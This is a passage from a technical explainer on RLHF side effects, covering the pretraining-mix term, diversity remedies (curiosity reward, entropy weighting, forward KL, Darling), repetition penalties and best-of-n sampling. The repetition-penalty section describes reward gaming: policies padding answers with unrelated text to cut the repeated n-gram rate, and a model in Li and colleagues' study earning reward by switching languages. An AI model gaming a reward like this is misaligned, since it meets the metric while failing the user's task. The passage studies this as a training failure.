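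$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term, which keeps training the model to predict ordinary text while PPO adjusts the model's own answers.

This reduced the performance losses on every dataset, and the model even beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests. Raising β worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference policy didn't help much either.

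The largest model's whole training run, including the pretraining term, took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. But the method requires suitable pretraining data, which developers who start from someone else's model may not have.

There is little reason to expect the extra term to cure repetitive answers. Labelers liked the models about equally with and without it, and the tests that improved measured comprehension and translation rather than repetition.

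### Remedies for diversity loss

Sun and colleagues added a curiosity reward to PPO. A small network predicts the reference model's next internal state from its current one and the token the policy has just chosen. The extra reward increases with the prediction error. The network keeps learning, so familiar choices soon receive little reward. The reward applies only when the chosen token isn't the policy's most likely one, which is the case for about 20% of tokens. Applying it to every token didn't increase diversity on summaries and lowered the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88.

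On Reddit summaries, diversity was 16.66% higher than with ordinary PPO for Gemma-2B and 6.22% higher for Gemma-7B. These figures average the percentage improvements on four metrics, and they look less impressive next to the SFT model:

| Gemma-2B | SFT | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (higher is more varied) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
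| Reward model score | −0.52 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The curiosity reward recovered about 40% of the variety PPO had removed when measured by EAD, but less than 20% when measured by embeddings. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 13% and 6%. Quality did not fall on this task, although it was measured with the same reward model used in PPO training. In a separate test on general questions, GPT-4 also gave the curiosity-trained models higher scores than the ordinary PPO models.

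Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into an entropy term with weight α and a closeness term with weight β. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, this is the usual solution. Doubling α takes the square root of every completion's probability and rescales the results. If the usual policy splits probability 99.9/0.1 between two answers, the new one splits it about 97/3.

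The experiments used Mistral-7B trained with a version of DPO, not PPO. At similar quality, its answers were more varied than those of an ordinary DPO model sampled at a higher temperature. On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than the ordinary DPO model. Ordinary DPO remained better on easy and medium problems, where variety matters less.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) retested this method against two of their own in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. Their main method searches for the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least as much reward as ordinary RLHF. A variant also limits the KL divergence. GPT-4o scored quality out of 10, and diversity was the average of three measures.

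| | Llama 8B, diversity | Llama 8B, quality | Qwen 7B, diversity | Qwen 7B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.5 | 7.67 | 37.3 | 7.78 |
| Standard preference training | 38.0 | 7.80 | 37.0 | 7.90 |
| Separate weights | 37.2 | 6.71 | 40.8 | 7.82 |
| Quality-constrained entropy | 39.2 | 7.84 | 38.7 | 7.92 |
| The same with a KL limit | 39.7 | 7.31 | 38.3 | 7.96 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that separate weights often increase diversity but reduce quality. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, separate weights raised diversity but left quality below the starting model's. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they lowered both.

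This isn't strong evidence against the idea. The loss for the variant with a KL limit is algebraically the same as Slocum and colleagues' loss, with α at 0.014 and β at 0.01, so the differences between those two rows must come from the weights chosen or other training details. Both versions lowered the Llama model's quality, which suggests that the weights need tuning for each model.

The main method's optimal policy is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the reward and λ sets its strength, with no reference policy. This is attractive with a perfect reward, because equally good answers get the same probability. With a learned reward, a garbled answer that happens to score well gets as much probability as a good answer with the same score. Pan and colleagues saw a related failure in their GRPO-style training on maths, where entropy rose too far and the reward collapsed until they encouraged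 entropy only on correct answers. A program can identify correct maths answers, but training on human preferences has no equally reliable test.

DPH-RL, the forward-KL method that Li and colleagues present in *The Choice of Divergence*, also relies on checked answers. It applies forward KL only to problems that the starting model nearly always solves, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL term on the rest.

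Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the BIRD dataset to write database queries, then tested it on BIRD and on Spider, a dataset it had not trained on.

| | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |

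Forward KL was no better than reverse KL on BIRD, but it kept more of the model's old ability on Spider. It also saves memory, because the reference model doesn't have to run during training. It may give worse results with human preferences, since Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which forward KL made DPO and PPO models more varied but less well aligned with those preferences.

The largest gain came from rewarding differences in meaning directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Darling, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of other answers to the same prompt that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of them differs from two of the other three jokes, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

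Ordinary GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt. With Darling, the average was 5.49, and a GPT-4o judge also preferred the Darling model's answers more often. Darling needs a classifier to detect whether two answers mean the same thing. The classifier learned from human labels for general prompts and from another language model's labels for maths. PPO could use the same reward if it sampled several answers per prompt, but the experiments used only GRPO.

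### Repetition penalties

A developer can discourage loops by subtracting the repeated 4-gram rate from the reward. This should help if the reward model scores repetitive text too highly, but the policy can learn to lower the rate while still repeating itself. Three copies of a seven-word sentence have a rate of 0.61 if each word is one token. Adding 82 tokens of unrelated, non-repeating text lowers the rate to 0.11, even though all three copies remain. The policy could also restate the point in different words, or change a number in each copy.

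Something similar happened when Li and colleagues replaced Darling's classifier with a count of 4-grams that appear in no other answer. On maths problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its first-attempt accuracy averaged 22.5%, against 23.4% for ordinary GRPO. That reward encouraged differences between answers rather than within them, but a model can also satisfy a penalty on repeated n-grams without improving its answer.

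A fixed low score for answers that never end is harder to evade by adding text, but it doesn't penalize an answer that repeats itself ten times and then stops.

The sampling program can also penalise repetition without retraining. A common method divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared by a number such as 1.3. If a repeated token has a logit of 5 and a new one has 4, the repeated token's probability falls from 73% to 46%. This can break a loop, but it also penalises words that ought to recur, such as "the", a person's name or a variable in a program. A stricter method bans repeated n-grams. With a ban on repeated three-word phrases, an answer could mention "the European Union" only once.

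Raising the temperature can produce more nonsense. Suppose the model chooses each token from one good option and one nonsensical one, and picks the nonsensical one 0.1% of the time at temperature 1. A 100-token answer is then free of nonsense 90% of the time at temperature 1, but only 49% of the time at 1.4. In Slocum and colleagues' examples, stories sampled at 1.4 contained many non-words.

Penalties at sampling time are best left out of PPO training because they can distort the KL estimate, as top-k sampling can. They also don't fix the underlying fault in the weights, so the symptoms may return when someone runs the model with different settings.

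### Using best-of-n instead

Best-of-n avoids PPO's training faults because the SFT model's weights don't change. It also limits how far the output can move. If all scores differ, a completion that scores better than a share $u$ of the SFT model's completions becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable. Averaging the log of this factor over the selected completions gives the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

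Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ completions from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. No completion can become more than $n$ times as probable as it was under the SFT model, whereas PPO has no such limit. Best-of-$n$ still narrows the output, since with 16 samples, half of the selected answers come from the top-scoring 4% of the SFT model's completions.

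Sampling several outputs and keeping the one a reward model scores highest can improve quality a lot. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with 64 sampled summaries of each Reddit post. The selected summaries beat ordinary SFT summaries 85% of the time with one reward model and 90% with their best ensemble of reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so these figures may be too high.

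Best-of-n usually removes loops if the reward model scores them low. Even if the SFT model loops 80% of the time on a hard prompt, with n = 16 there is only a 3% chance that all the samples loop. But if the reward model scores loops too high, best-of-n may well select one when it appears. Even if only 5% of samples contain a loop, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 does.

Reward errors can therefore degrade best-of-n sampling too, though using an ensemble of reward models helps. Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores, at up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Generating and scoring that many samples for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU.

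Best-of-n uses extra compute on every request. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra completions each time, so after about 133,000 requests it has generated as many extra completions as a PPO run that samples 2 million. PPO also uses compute for gradient updates and failed runs, so the break-even point comes later. For a small service, or for checking whether a reward model is good enough to train against, best-of-n usually takes less compute overall. A service with millions of users has a much stronger reason to train the improvement into the model.
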